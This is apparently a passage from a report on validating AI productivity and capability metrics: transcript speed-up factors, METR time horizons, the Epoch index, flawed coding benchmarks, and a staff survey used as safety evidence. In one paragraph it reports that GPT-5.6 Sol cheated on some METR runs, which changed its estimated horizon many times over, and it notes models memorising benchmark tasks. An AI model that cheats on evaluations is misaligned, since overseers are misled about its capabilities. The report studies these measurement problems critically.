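| Ordinary new features | 10 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| New tools built from scratch | 20 | 2 | Yes | No |
| All tasks | 40 | 20 | | |

AI halves the time for all the tasks together, so the true factor is 2. The developer doesn't bother to use AI on the old code, so the transcripts give 30/10 = 3. The developer won't risk having to build the new tools by hand, so the trial gives 20/18 = 1.1. (In the formula for selection bias, the covariance between speed-up and being recorded is positive for the transcripts and negative for the trial.)

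The true productivity gain does not always lie between a transcript figure and a trial result. If the developer would never have built the new tools by hand and nobody needs them, the 20 hours spent with AI produced only 20 hours' worth of useful work. The gain in value is then zero, so even the trial's figure of 1.1 is too high.

### Activity compared with output

Some researchers count what developers produce before and after they start using AI, which avoids having to estimate how long the work would have taken without it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their merged pull requests within a year. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

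The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. But some of that increase might have happened without AI. The researchers compared each developer's change after adopting AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed constant. Their main estimate was that AI use at April 2026 levels multiplied the number of pull requests by 1.46.

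Even the 1.46 depends on the method. Two other methods compared adopters only with developers who hadn't yet adopted AI, and estimated average gains of 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with experience. Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so busy periods may have led to more AI use as well as the reverse.

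The evidence suggests that developers didn't reach the company's target for pull requests by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose faster than the total number of pull requests. These checks make it more likely that developers did more work, but they don't measure what the added code was worth.

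The count also leaves out changes in review and spending. Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests, and the share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. Spending on Claude Code per pull request rose more than tenfold between July 2025 and April 2026. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't increase, which is somewhat reassuring, but that measure would miss code that works now but is hard to maintain.

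Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the effect further, from lines of code to finished software. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. For developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, the estimated effects were:

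| What is counted | Amount with AI, relative to without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The same developers could therefore appear to have become 17 times as productive or 30% more productive, depending on what an organisation counts. Releases are closer to what users receive, but they are also an imperfect measure because one release can contain far more improvements than another.

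Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had risen in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, hadn't risen in any. The new apps may be worse, or users may need more time to find them. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. The study leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, whose users have less trouble finding it.

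The researchers' explanation is that people still have to review code, combine it and decide what to release. In their model, these steps and AI-written code are strong complements, meaning that more of one is worth little without more of the other. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25, where zero means code can't replace any of the human work and higher values mean it can replace more. If this is right, a metric that counts code will overstate the gain until AI also speeds up the later steps.

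### How much faster Anthropic's researchers work

These problems affect estimates of how far AI is speeding up AI research itself. In spring 2026, Anthropic published a staff survey about its model Mythos Preview, in which the median respondent reported a fourfold productivity gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that the company didn't explain what it meant by productivity. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, suggests defining the gain as how many times faster employees would have to work, without AI, for the company to be equally well off. Its best guess, which it gives with low confidence and low precision, is 1.55.

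Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, reached a higher estimate from Anthropic's code output. Anthropic reported that each contributor merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa starts from a standard economic formula:

gain in research output = (growth in code output)^(share of time spent coding before AI)

With half of researchers' time spent on coding, the gain is 8^0.5 = 2.83. Kwa lowers this to a central estimate of about 2.5 to allow for some code being less important. He notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

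The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between coding and other research work, but the gain stays between 2.75 and 2.91 for values from 0.5 to 2. If the two kinds of work are complements, researchers spend less time coding as it gets faster. Code output can then rise eightfold only if coding becomes much more than 8 times as fast, which frees more time for other work. The two effects roughly cancel.

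At the elasticity of 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated, Kwa's model gives a gain of about 2.5 only if coding has become around 270 times as fast, which is hard to believe. The elasticity may be higher at Anthropic, since Demirer and colleagues studied a different production process, or much of the eightfold increase in code may not be equivalent to what people wrote before.

Some evidence supports the second explanation. In METR's early-2025 trial, the ten developers with data for both conditions wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa's rough central figure is 1.83, which would reduce the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and the gain to 4.4^0.5 = 2.1. Researchers may also write code with AI that they would not have written by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks.

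In the same formula, Redwood Research's figure of 1.55 would correspond to 2.4 times as much code of the old kind, so 70% of the eightfold total would have to be padding or nearly worthless. A fourfold gain would require 16 times as much code of the old kind, unless AI also helped a lot with work other than coding. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much of the new code is useful. Anthropic could investigate this by having engineers rate the usefulness of a random sample of old and new pull requests without knowing their dates.

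Even a correct figure for how much faster researchers work wouldn't measure how much AI progress has sped up, because progress also depends on computing power. Redwood Research estimates that employees working four times as fast would make AI progress only about 1.75 times as fast. Anthropic's statement that AI hadn't come close to doubling the company's overall pace of progress is therefore compatible with Kwa's estimate.

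METR recommends that AI companies survey staff about the value of their work rather than its speed, and preferably ask managers or productivity researchers rather than the people doing the work. METR's own survey shows that this is only a partial solution. METR reviewed seven respondents who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results of the work for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

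### What a direct test would look like

To validate the time savings factor, researchers would have to calculate it from transcripts and measure it in an experiment for the same people and tasks. Deng lists this as future work, and the studies by Anthropic and Epoch AI don't include such a test either. For surveys, METR knew of only one study as of May 2026 that had both survey answers and experimental results for the same people and the same measure, its own early-2025 trial. The survey answers in that trial got the direction of the effect wrong.

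In a direct test, developers might list all their tasks for the next month and mark those they would drop if they couldn't use AI. The researchers would set the marked tasks aside and randomly allow or forbid AI on each of the others. They would freeze the judge's prompt in advance and run it on the transcripts from the tasks with AI. Suppose the averages per task were:

| | AI allowed | AI forbidden |
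|---|---|---|
| Judge's estimate of time without AI | 6 hours | |
| Time counted in 10-minute windows | 2 hours | |
| Time actually spent | 2.5 hours | 4 hours |

The transcripts give a factor of 6/2 = 3, but the experiment gives 4/2.5 = 1.6. Random assignment makes the two groups of tasks alike on average, so the tasks done with AI would have taken about 4 hours without it. The judge's estimate of 6 hours was therefore 1.5 times the correct figure, and the 10-minute windows missed a fifth of the 2.5 hours spent. Together these errors account for the whole gap, since 1.5 × 1.25 = 3/1.6.

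METR's second trial suggests that such a test is feasible. Its interval for new developers was 24 percentage points wide, too wide to show whether AI helped them at all. But a speedup by a factor of 1.6 cuts the time per task by 37.5%, and a factor of 3 cuts it by 67%, so a trial with similar precision could probably distinguish the two factors.

Before a company uses transcript factors to compare teams or individuals, it should check whether the developers with the highest factors also gain the most in the experiment, even if the average is correct. If the transcripts don't predict gains more accurately than a baseline that assigns everyone the average experimental gain, the company shouldn't use them to rank people.

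The greatest difficulty would be getting developers to submit the tasks on which AI helps most. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. Another option is to give every developer the same tasks. This would prevent them from holding any back, but the tasks might not represent their normal work. The tasks that developers would drop without AI need a separate test. Timing these tasks when done by hand would show how long they take but not whether they are worth doing. Managers could instead judge how useful the finished work was without being told who or what produced it.

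## Trends fitted to past benchmark results and how they predicted later models

Governments and companies also have to plan for AI models that nobody has built yet. Forecasters often predict what these models will be able to do by extending a line through the benchmark results of earlier ones. The two best-known measures for this are METR's time horizon, which measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, and Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, as calling METR's tasks "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

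### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, had skilled people and AI models attempt the same software and research tasks. There were 170 tasks, and people needed between one second and 30 hours for each. Each model tried each task about eight times, and a program scored the attempts. For each model, the researchers fitted the curve

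p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time that people took, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. The fit finds β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h, which is the model's 50% time horizon, because p is 50% when t equals h.

For example, a model with a 50% horizon of one hour and a β of 0.86 should complete 77% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon, or 12 minutes. In the study, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

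The second step is a straight line through the logarithms of the models' horizons:

log h = a + b × release date

The doubling time is log 2 divided by b. For models released from 2019 to 2025, it was 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240), or about seven months. Extending the line gave a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in about mid-2029. Even if every horizon were ten times too long, that date would be only about two years later, because a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings.

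The horizon refers to human working time, and a model may finish a one-hour task in minutes. METR (2026) stresses that the horizon is not how long a model can work alone, which is a common misreading.

### How later choices change the trend

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models using 228 tasks, most of them from the original suite. The doubling time now depended heavily on which models the trend line was fitted to. The last column below shows when the horizon would reach 167 hours, starting from the 320 minutes that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

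| Models used | Doubling time | Growth per year | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025, original tasks | 207 days | 3.4 times | September 2028 |
| 2023 onward, new tasks | 131 days | 6.9 times | September 2027 |
| 2024 onward, new tasks | 89 days | 17 times | February 2027 |

Fitting the trend to a shorter window makes sense if progress sped up, because older models would then make the line too shallow. Kwa and colleagues had already found that OpenAI's o3 lay significantly above the long-run trend. But a shorter window contains fewer models, and choosing the window after seeing the results can move the forecast by a year and a half.

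The fitted trend also depends on the choice of tasks. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 on the new ones, although the two sets of models differed slightly. On the new tasks, the estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214. A line through only those two models would have a doubling time of 5.2 months on the old tasks and 3.6 months on the new ones.

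METR also had to correct its fitting method, which until March 2026 penalised steep curves and so made every curve a little too flat. A strong model completes most tasks in the suite, so its predicted success rate drops to 50% only among the longest tasks, and a flatter curve drops to 50% at a longer task length. When METR (2026) removed the penalty, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

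Even without the penalty, the curve can give a better model a shorter horizon. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours. When METR's analyst changed all of the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the estimate fell to 9 hours, because those few failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve.

Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public lowered Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. The difference came almost entirely from a few machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. The high scores may therefore be genuine, but the estimate still depends heavily on those few tasks.

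How cheating is scored has an even larger effect. METR's figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs where the model cheated. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, which equals about 18 months of progress at one doubling every four months.

### A worked check on a later model

A simple out-of-sample test uses an earlier model's result to predict a later one's. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes in METR's January 2026 table. Claude Opus 4.5 came out nine months later. A seven-month doubling time predicts a horizon of 60 × 2^(9/7) = 146 minutes for it, and a four-month doubling time predicts 60 × 2^(9/4) = 285 minutes. METR measured 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729.

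The four-month prediction is close, while the seven-month prediction is too low by a factor of 2.2 and falls outside the interval. Both are more accurate than the naive baseline, which assumes no change and is too low by a factor of 5.3.

This result depends on the starting model and the tasks, as two other versions of the test show:

| Starting point | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling | Measured for Opus 4.5 |
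|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, new tasks (60 minutes) | 146 | 285 | 320 (170 to 729) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, old tasks (56 minutes) | 137 | 266 | 289 (110 to 1,268) |
| o3, new tasks (121 minutes) | 242 | 407 | 320 (170 to 729) |

On the old tasks, the seven-month prediction lies inside the interval. When both predictions start from o3, released in April 2025, one is too low and the other too high by about the same factor. Any error in the starting model's horizon carries over to the prediction, whereas a line fitted to many models averages out some of these errors.

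The comparison is also unfairly favourable to the four-month rate, because that rate became popular after the faster results were in. A fairer comparison uses the 143-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues estimated from 2024 models alone. It predicts 225 minutes, which is too low but inside the interval. The evidence therefore favours a doubling time shorter than seven months, but one pair of models isn't enough to distinguish four months from five.

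### Published checks and dated forecasts

Kwa and colleagues fitted a line to models from 2023 to 2025, leaving out the shortest tasks, and found that it was consistent with the trend since 2019. This makes it less likely that the short tasks created the trend, but the researchers already knew the earlier results.

METR also applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. Horizons again grew exponentially, but they doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The benchmark's task-time estimates may be part of the reason. They were for engineers who already knew the code, and they were especially low for the easiest tasks compared with the times of METR's contractors. That would make weak models' horizons look too short and the growth look too fast.

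*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the economics of coding agents, fitted the trend to models released before coding agents took off and compared the predictions with later models. The study warns that such a test can't validate the future path. It also followed METR's rule of leaving out models with horizons above 16 hours when fitting the line. The rule excludes unreliable measurements, but it can also hide an acceleration because it removes the models with the highest results.

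Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made a dated forecast on 14 January 2026. As Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recounts, the best model then had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because progress might have sped up, she chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. (A four-month doubling time would have given about 48 hours.)

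By early March, METR had estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and Cotra judged her forecast much too conservative, though she didn't take the 12 hours literally. Going from five hours to 12 in two and a half months is a doubling every two months. If the 7-hour estimate from private tasks is more accurate, and the older model's five hours is right, the doubling time is nearly five months, which is much less surprising. The interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, includes both estimates.

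Cotra's forecast soon became hard to score. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours (interval 8.5 to 55), which METR considered the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. Almost all of Cotra's 15-to-40-hour range lies above that limit. Anyone who makes a forecast like this also needs a test that can still measure the predicted values when the forecast comes due.

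Pimpale and colleagues made two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified that were far apart because each assumed a different agent set-up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of that benchmark with their simple set-up and 62.2% with the best public one. Their two forecasts for Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, were only 11 points apart, at 55% and 66%, probably because developers had put less effort into set-ups for it. Forecasters therefore need to say in advance which set-up counts, or almost any result between the two figures could be called a success.

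Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the curve METR uses to relate a model's success on a task to the time the task takes humans. Using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models, they let the data determine how difficulty varies with human time, rather than assuming that it rises steadily with the logarithm of that time. They split the 79 families of similar tasks into five groups, fitted the curves on four and predicted success on the fifth. Both of their new methods beat METR's on all 12 scores they calculated, including versions of the Brier score, though much of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

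The test covers known models on new tasks, so it doesn't show whether the trend will continue. Nguyen and Fithian don't use release dates in their curves, and they don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to its measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgment. Models also had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful.

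### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index can use many more benchmarks than METR's method, which requires knowing how long people take on every task. The index uses the formula that Ho and colleagues used for incomplete tables of scores, score = σ(α × (C − D)), to estimate every model's ability C and every benchmark's difficulty D together. Nguyen and Fithian note that the resulting score is harder to interpret than a length of time.

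In this invented example, α is 1 and no model has taken every benchmark:

| | Benchmark X | Benchmark Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | not run |
| Model B | 73% | 27% |
| Model C | not run | 50% |

Since σ(0) is 50% and σ(1) is 73%, the scores on X put model B one unit above model A. The scores on Y put model C one unit above B, so C is two units above A, although A and C have no benchmark in common. If X's difficulty is set at zero, the three abilities are 0, 1 and 2.

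Suppose somebody runs model A on benchmark Y. The formula predicts 12%, but the model scores 27%, the same as model B. No set of abilities now fits all five scores exactly. A least-squares fit to the log-odds of the scores changes the abilities from 0, 1 and 2 to 0.25, 0.75 and 1.5. Model C's lead over model A shrinks from 2 units to 1.25, even though nobody has retested model C.

Past values of an index like Epoch AI's can change whenever Epoch AI adds a benchmark or a model. A forecaster who predicts a certain score by a certain date should therefore record which version of the index they mean, or instead predict the difference between two models' scores in the same version.

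The index's zero point and units are also arbitrary. Adding 100 to every C and D leaves all the predicted scores the same, and so does doubling every C and D while halving α. A model with a score of 160 therefore isn't twice as capable as one with 80.

Ho and colleagues' test of dropping random benchmarks is evidence that no small group of benchmarks produced the trend. To test prediction, a researcher would keep the benchmark difficulties fixed, estimate a new model's ability from half of its scores, and predict the other half. Testing the trend as well would require predicting the model's ability before any of its scores existed.

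Some forecasters convert the index into time horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam describes a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the strongest models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

Small errors in the rule grow quickly beyond the range of models METR has measured. For a model 20 points above the last measured one, five points per doubling gives a horizon 16 times as long, while four gives 32 times and six gives about 10 times.

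METR also used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate how much faster the company's models are improving. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) gives the estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If METR chose October because the trend seemed to change then, the interval is too narrow, because picking a date for its results exaggerates the change, just as picking the best of 20 prompts by score exaggerates how good that prompt is.

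The estimate also depends on models that the public can't test. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A reader who looked only at public models could plausibly see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. Including unreleased models gives a better picture of what Anthropic can do, but comparing them with competitors' released models would exaggerate its lead.

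### What a straight line on a logarithmic scale can support

Time horizons have risen along a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that many readers' conclusion from this, that AI capability is growing exponentially, requires a scale on which each step is always the same amount of capability, as a degree Celsius is always the same difference in temperature. No such scale exists for AI, so a straight line in one measure could be a curve in another.

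Nguyen and Fithian found that among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any harder for AI models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

Lewis's objection doesn't affect the narrower claim that the length of METR-style tasks models can complete doubles every few months. Minutes are a proper scale, and the claim can be right or wrong. It becomes a claim about capability only if difficulty increases consistently with task length. Nguyen and Fithian found that human time predicts difficulty well across the suite as a whole, but they see no reason to assume that this will hold for much longer tasks.

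The small number of long tasks is a separate problem. In January, METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. It had timed people on five of them, and the other times were estimates. METR's analysis suggests that correcting for noise in the task times could reduce Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR considers this very uncertain. By February, METR (2026) described even the enlarged suite as "nearly saturated".

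One critic argues in *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* that the intervals are too wide to show progress over short periods. The intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although the critic considers Claude 3.5 Sonnet obviously better. But overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are indistinguishable. Both models were tested on the same tasks, so an unusually hard set would lower both estimates and have less effect on the difference between them.

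Kwa and colleagues defend the trend by arguing that errors in the time horizons are highly correlated, so they trust the slope of the line more than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, supports them. It allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and for failed human attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human completion times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter.

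This defence works best when an error affects all models equally. GPT-4's horizon depends mostly on tasks of a few minutes and Opus 4.6's on tasks of many hours, so an error that affects only the long tasks would change the slope of the trend line. METR's change of tasks in January steepened the line by lowering GPT-4's horizon and raising GPT-5's. ErnestScribbler names another possible error that would affect the slope. If METR gave harder tasks to faster people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest. The public data can't rule this out.

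Defenders also point to the cost of making tasks. In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the METR researchers said they had made about as few tasks as they could while keeping the error bars acceptable. That was reasonable for showing a trend over six years, but it is less suitable for deciding whether this year's models are ahead of that trend.

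Another dispute concerns the kind of task tested. Software can score every task in the original suite, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts, works best on such tasks. The paper also takes the clear trend as a sign that METR is measuring something real. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks for "messiness", such as novelty or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate.

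Naam compares the trend with real work inside AI companies and finds that models complete 80% of tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons calculated from the Epoch index are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google figure. Part of this gap may arise because the people whose work was timed knew the code to different degrees. On a small set of METR's own coding tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If OpenAI's figures refer to its experienced staff and METR's to people new to the code, the OpenAI gap shrinks from 33 times to between about 2 and 7 times.

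Naam also argues that progress on real work is much slower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives these estimated success rates for agents working alone on the company's research tasks:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's formula can turn these figures into rough horizons, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths. The 50% horizon rises from about 51 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months, which is close to METR's trend. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, a rate that would double it in 19 months. The 50% horizon grew faster because success rates rose more on the longer tasks, which makes the fitted curve flatter.

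The 80% figures are the less reliable of the two because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than any in the table. But they show how Naam can see slow progress in data that also fit a fast trend. Someone who wants to know when agents can work without close checking should look at the 80% horizon or higher and measure it directly on short tasks.

Both horizons also depend on the mix of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. If staff handed over more monitoring and less coding next year, the horizons could rise without any improvement in the models.

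## What an institution should require before and after it adopts a metric

Organisations often rely on a metric for years before anyone except its developer tests it. If the metric then fails a test, they may find it hard to give up because staff have built their work around it.

### A sepsis score in hundreds of hospitals

Epic Systems, which sells medical-record software, released a model in 2018 that scores hospital patients on their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*) and found an *area under the curve* of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The area under the curve is the chance that a patient who develops sepsis has a higher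 score than a patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* traces the gap to Epic's choice of target outcome. Epic took its sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently. It also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that outcome by picking out patients whose doctors are already treating them. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the one Medicare and the CDC use, and excluded scores produced after a clinician had acted.

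Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. One of the researchers, Karandeep Singh, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition of sepsis. But hospitals want such a model mainly to find sepsis that their doctors haven't noticed yet, and Epic's figure didn't measure that. The model raised an alert for nearly one in five patients, and only 12% of them had sepsis. It therefore correctly flagged about 2.4% of all patients, but 7% had sepsis, so it missed about two-thirds of the cases.

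Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, although no independent test at several health systems had been published. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) then reported one, covering 227,091 patient visits at four systems. The area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92, about as good as the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. A developer's own figures can therefore be accurate, but hospitals had no way of knowing which version's figures were.

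Even these results leave out some of the patients who matter most. The second version can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before that. At the University of Michigan, this removed 30% of the sepsis cases.

### Two coding benchmarks that OpenAI recommended and dropped

In AI evaluation, the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified had a similar history. Each of its 500 tasks gives an agent a bug report from a real software project, and hidden tests check the agent's fix. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, after three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks. Leading developers then reported their new models' scores on it, and OpenAI used it to help track the capabilities covered by its safety framework.

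In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores. At least six engineers had reviewed each of 138 tasks that one of its models, o3, often failed, and 59.4% of these tasks had serious faults. In one, the hidden tests required a function with a particular name that the task description never mentioned. If about 82 of the 500 tasks were nearly impossible, a model that solved all the others would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. (Pimpale and colleagues had forecast 87% for January 2026, so the faults may have made a reasonable forecast look too optimistic.)

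OpenAI also found that models from three companies could reproduce the official fix or the exact wording of some tasks, which means the models had seen those tasks in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. A rising score could therefore reflect memory as well as skill.

Some of the benchmark's problems had been public for months. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) had cited evidence that wrong fixes could pass the hidden tests and that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard places were incorrect as a result.

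OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, after checking it for leaked answers but before auditing its tasks. It withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 to be. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks as closely, so the true share could be higher.

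These counts also cast doubt on the high scores. The best model passed 587 of the 731 tasks (80.3%). If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so at least 56 of the model's passes were on broken tasks. Using the engineers' count, at least 105 were. Some of these passes may be correct solutions, but others may be incomplete fixes that weak tests didn't catch.

### What existing rules ask for

Since 2011, US banks have had guidance on testing their statistical models. The Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced it in April 2026 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Under the new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the people who challenge a model should have relevant expertise, enough independence to be objective and enough authority to get it changed, but they don't have to belong to a separate department. Developers may test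 the model on held-out or later data, and validation also compares its outputs with what happened. If the errors exceed the bank's own limits, the bank should consider adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model. Models the bank buys should be checked in the same way, even if the seller keeps the code secret.

The guidance would do little to help a bank that wanted to use the retry rate to choose a coding agent. It excludes generative and agentic AI, as well as simple arithmetic, which is all the retry rate involves. It leaves banks to work out their own controls for tools it doesn't cover. It also isn't enforceable, as the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) stresses, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices. The OCC says that it and the other two regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use AI.

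Medicine has detailed standards for studies of prediction models. Wong, Currey and colleagues followed one, TRIPOD+AI, which sets out what researchers should report. A related tool, PROBAST+AI, helps readers judge how likely a study is to be biased. Neither requires anyone to study a model before a hospital starts using it.

Zhu and colleagues offer a checklist for AI benchmarks. It covers whether an agent needs the ability in question to complete each task, whether a passing result means the agent completed the task, and whether the benchmark's makers report its limitations. Of ten popular benchmarks, seven had faults in the tasks, seven had faults in the scoring and all ten had gaps in reporting. The checklist includes advice for benchmark makers on how to report and interpret scores when a benchmark can't meet a requirement. The joint paper on transcript scanners, to which CAISI contributed,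 also offers evaluators examples and practical advice.

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have independent outside evaluators test models that carry systemic risk, with some exceptions.

None of these documents gives a numerical pass mark for a metric. That is reasonable, since the right number depends on the decision, but it means each institution has to set its own.

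### A staff survey used as safety evidence

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows what can happen without a suitable pass mark. In it, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. The model did too well on most of Anthropic's automated tests for them to be informative, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

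METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest available answer in the survey of 16 employees was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The survey therefore could not have shown that the risk was very low, because the result would have been the same whether all the employees thought the chance was 40% or 1%.

Five of the 16 employees initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic followed up only with these five, and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had less faith in the model after reflection. METR read summaries of these conversations and saw no reason to suspect strong pressure. It considers the selective follow-up and the small sample minor issues. But following up only with these five could correct answers that were too high but not ones that were too low. METR also faulted Anthropic for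 counting one of the five as a "no" when that person never answered the question directly.

METR also doubted that the surveyed employees could judge the model's potential accurately, since developers in its own trial had been so wrong about whether AI sped up their work. It objected to the reasoning too, because an AI that ran all the experiments while people chose the research direction could speed up AI development enormously without replacing every researcher.

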